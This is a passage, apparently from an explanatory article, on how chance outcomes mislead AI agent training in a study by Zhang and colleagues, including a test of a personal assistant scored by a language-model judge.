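and the agent moves towards B. Every surprise in this example is luck, and more runs would not correct the error. An agent that answered "uncertain" for both actions would avoid it, because Zhang and colleagues treat such runs as neutral.

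Science questions with fixed answers involve little chance, so those results can't show how often such reversals happen. Zhang and colleagues also tested a personal assistant that talked with a simulated user while a language model judged its replies. At the standard setting, the method raised average scores by 4 to 15 points, depending on the training method they combined it with. To measure the effect of luck, researchers would need tasks with known odds, where they could check whether the agent learns to prefer the action more likely to succeed.
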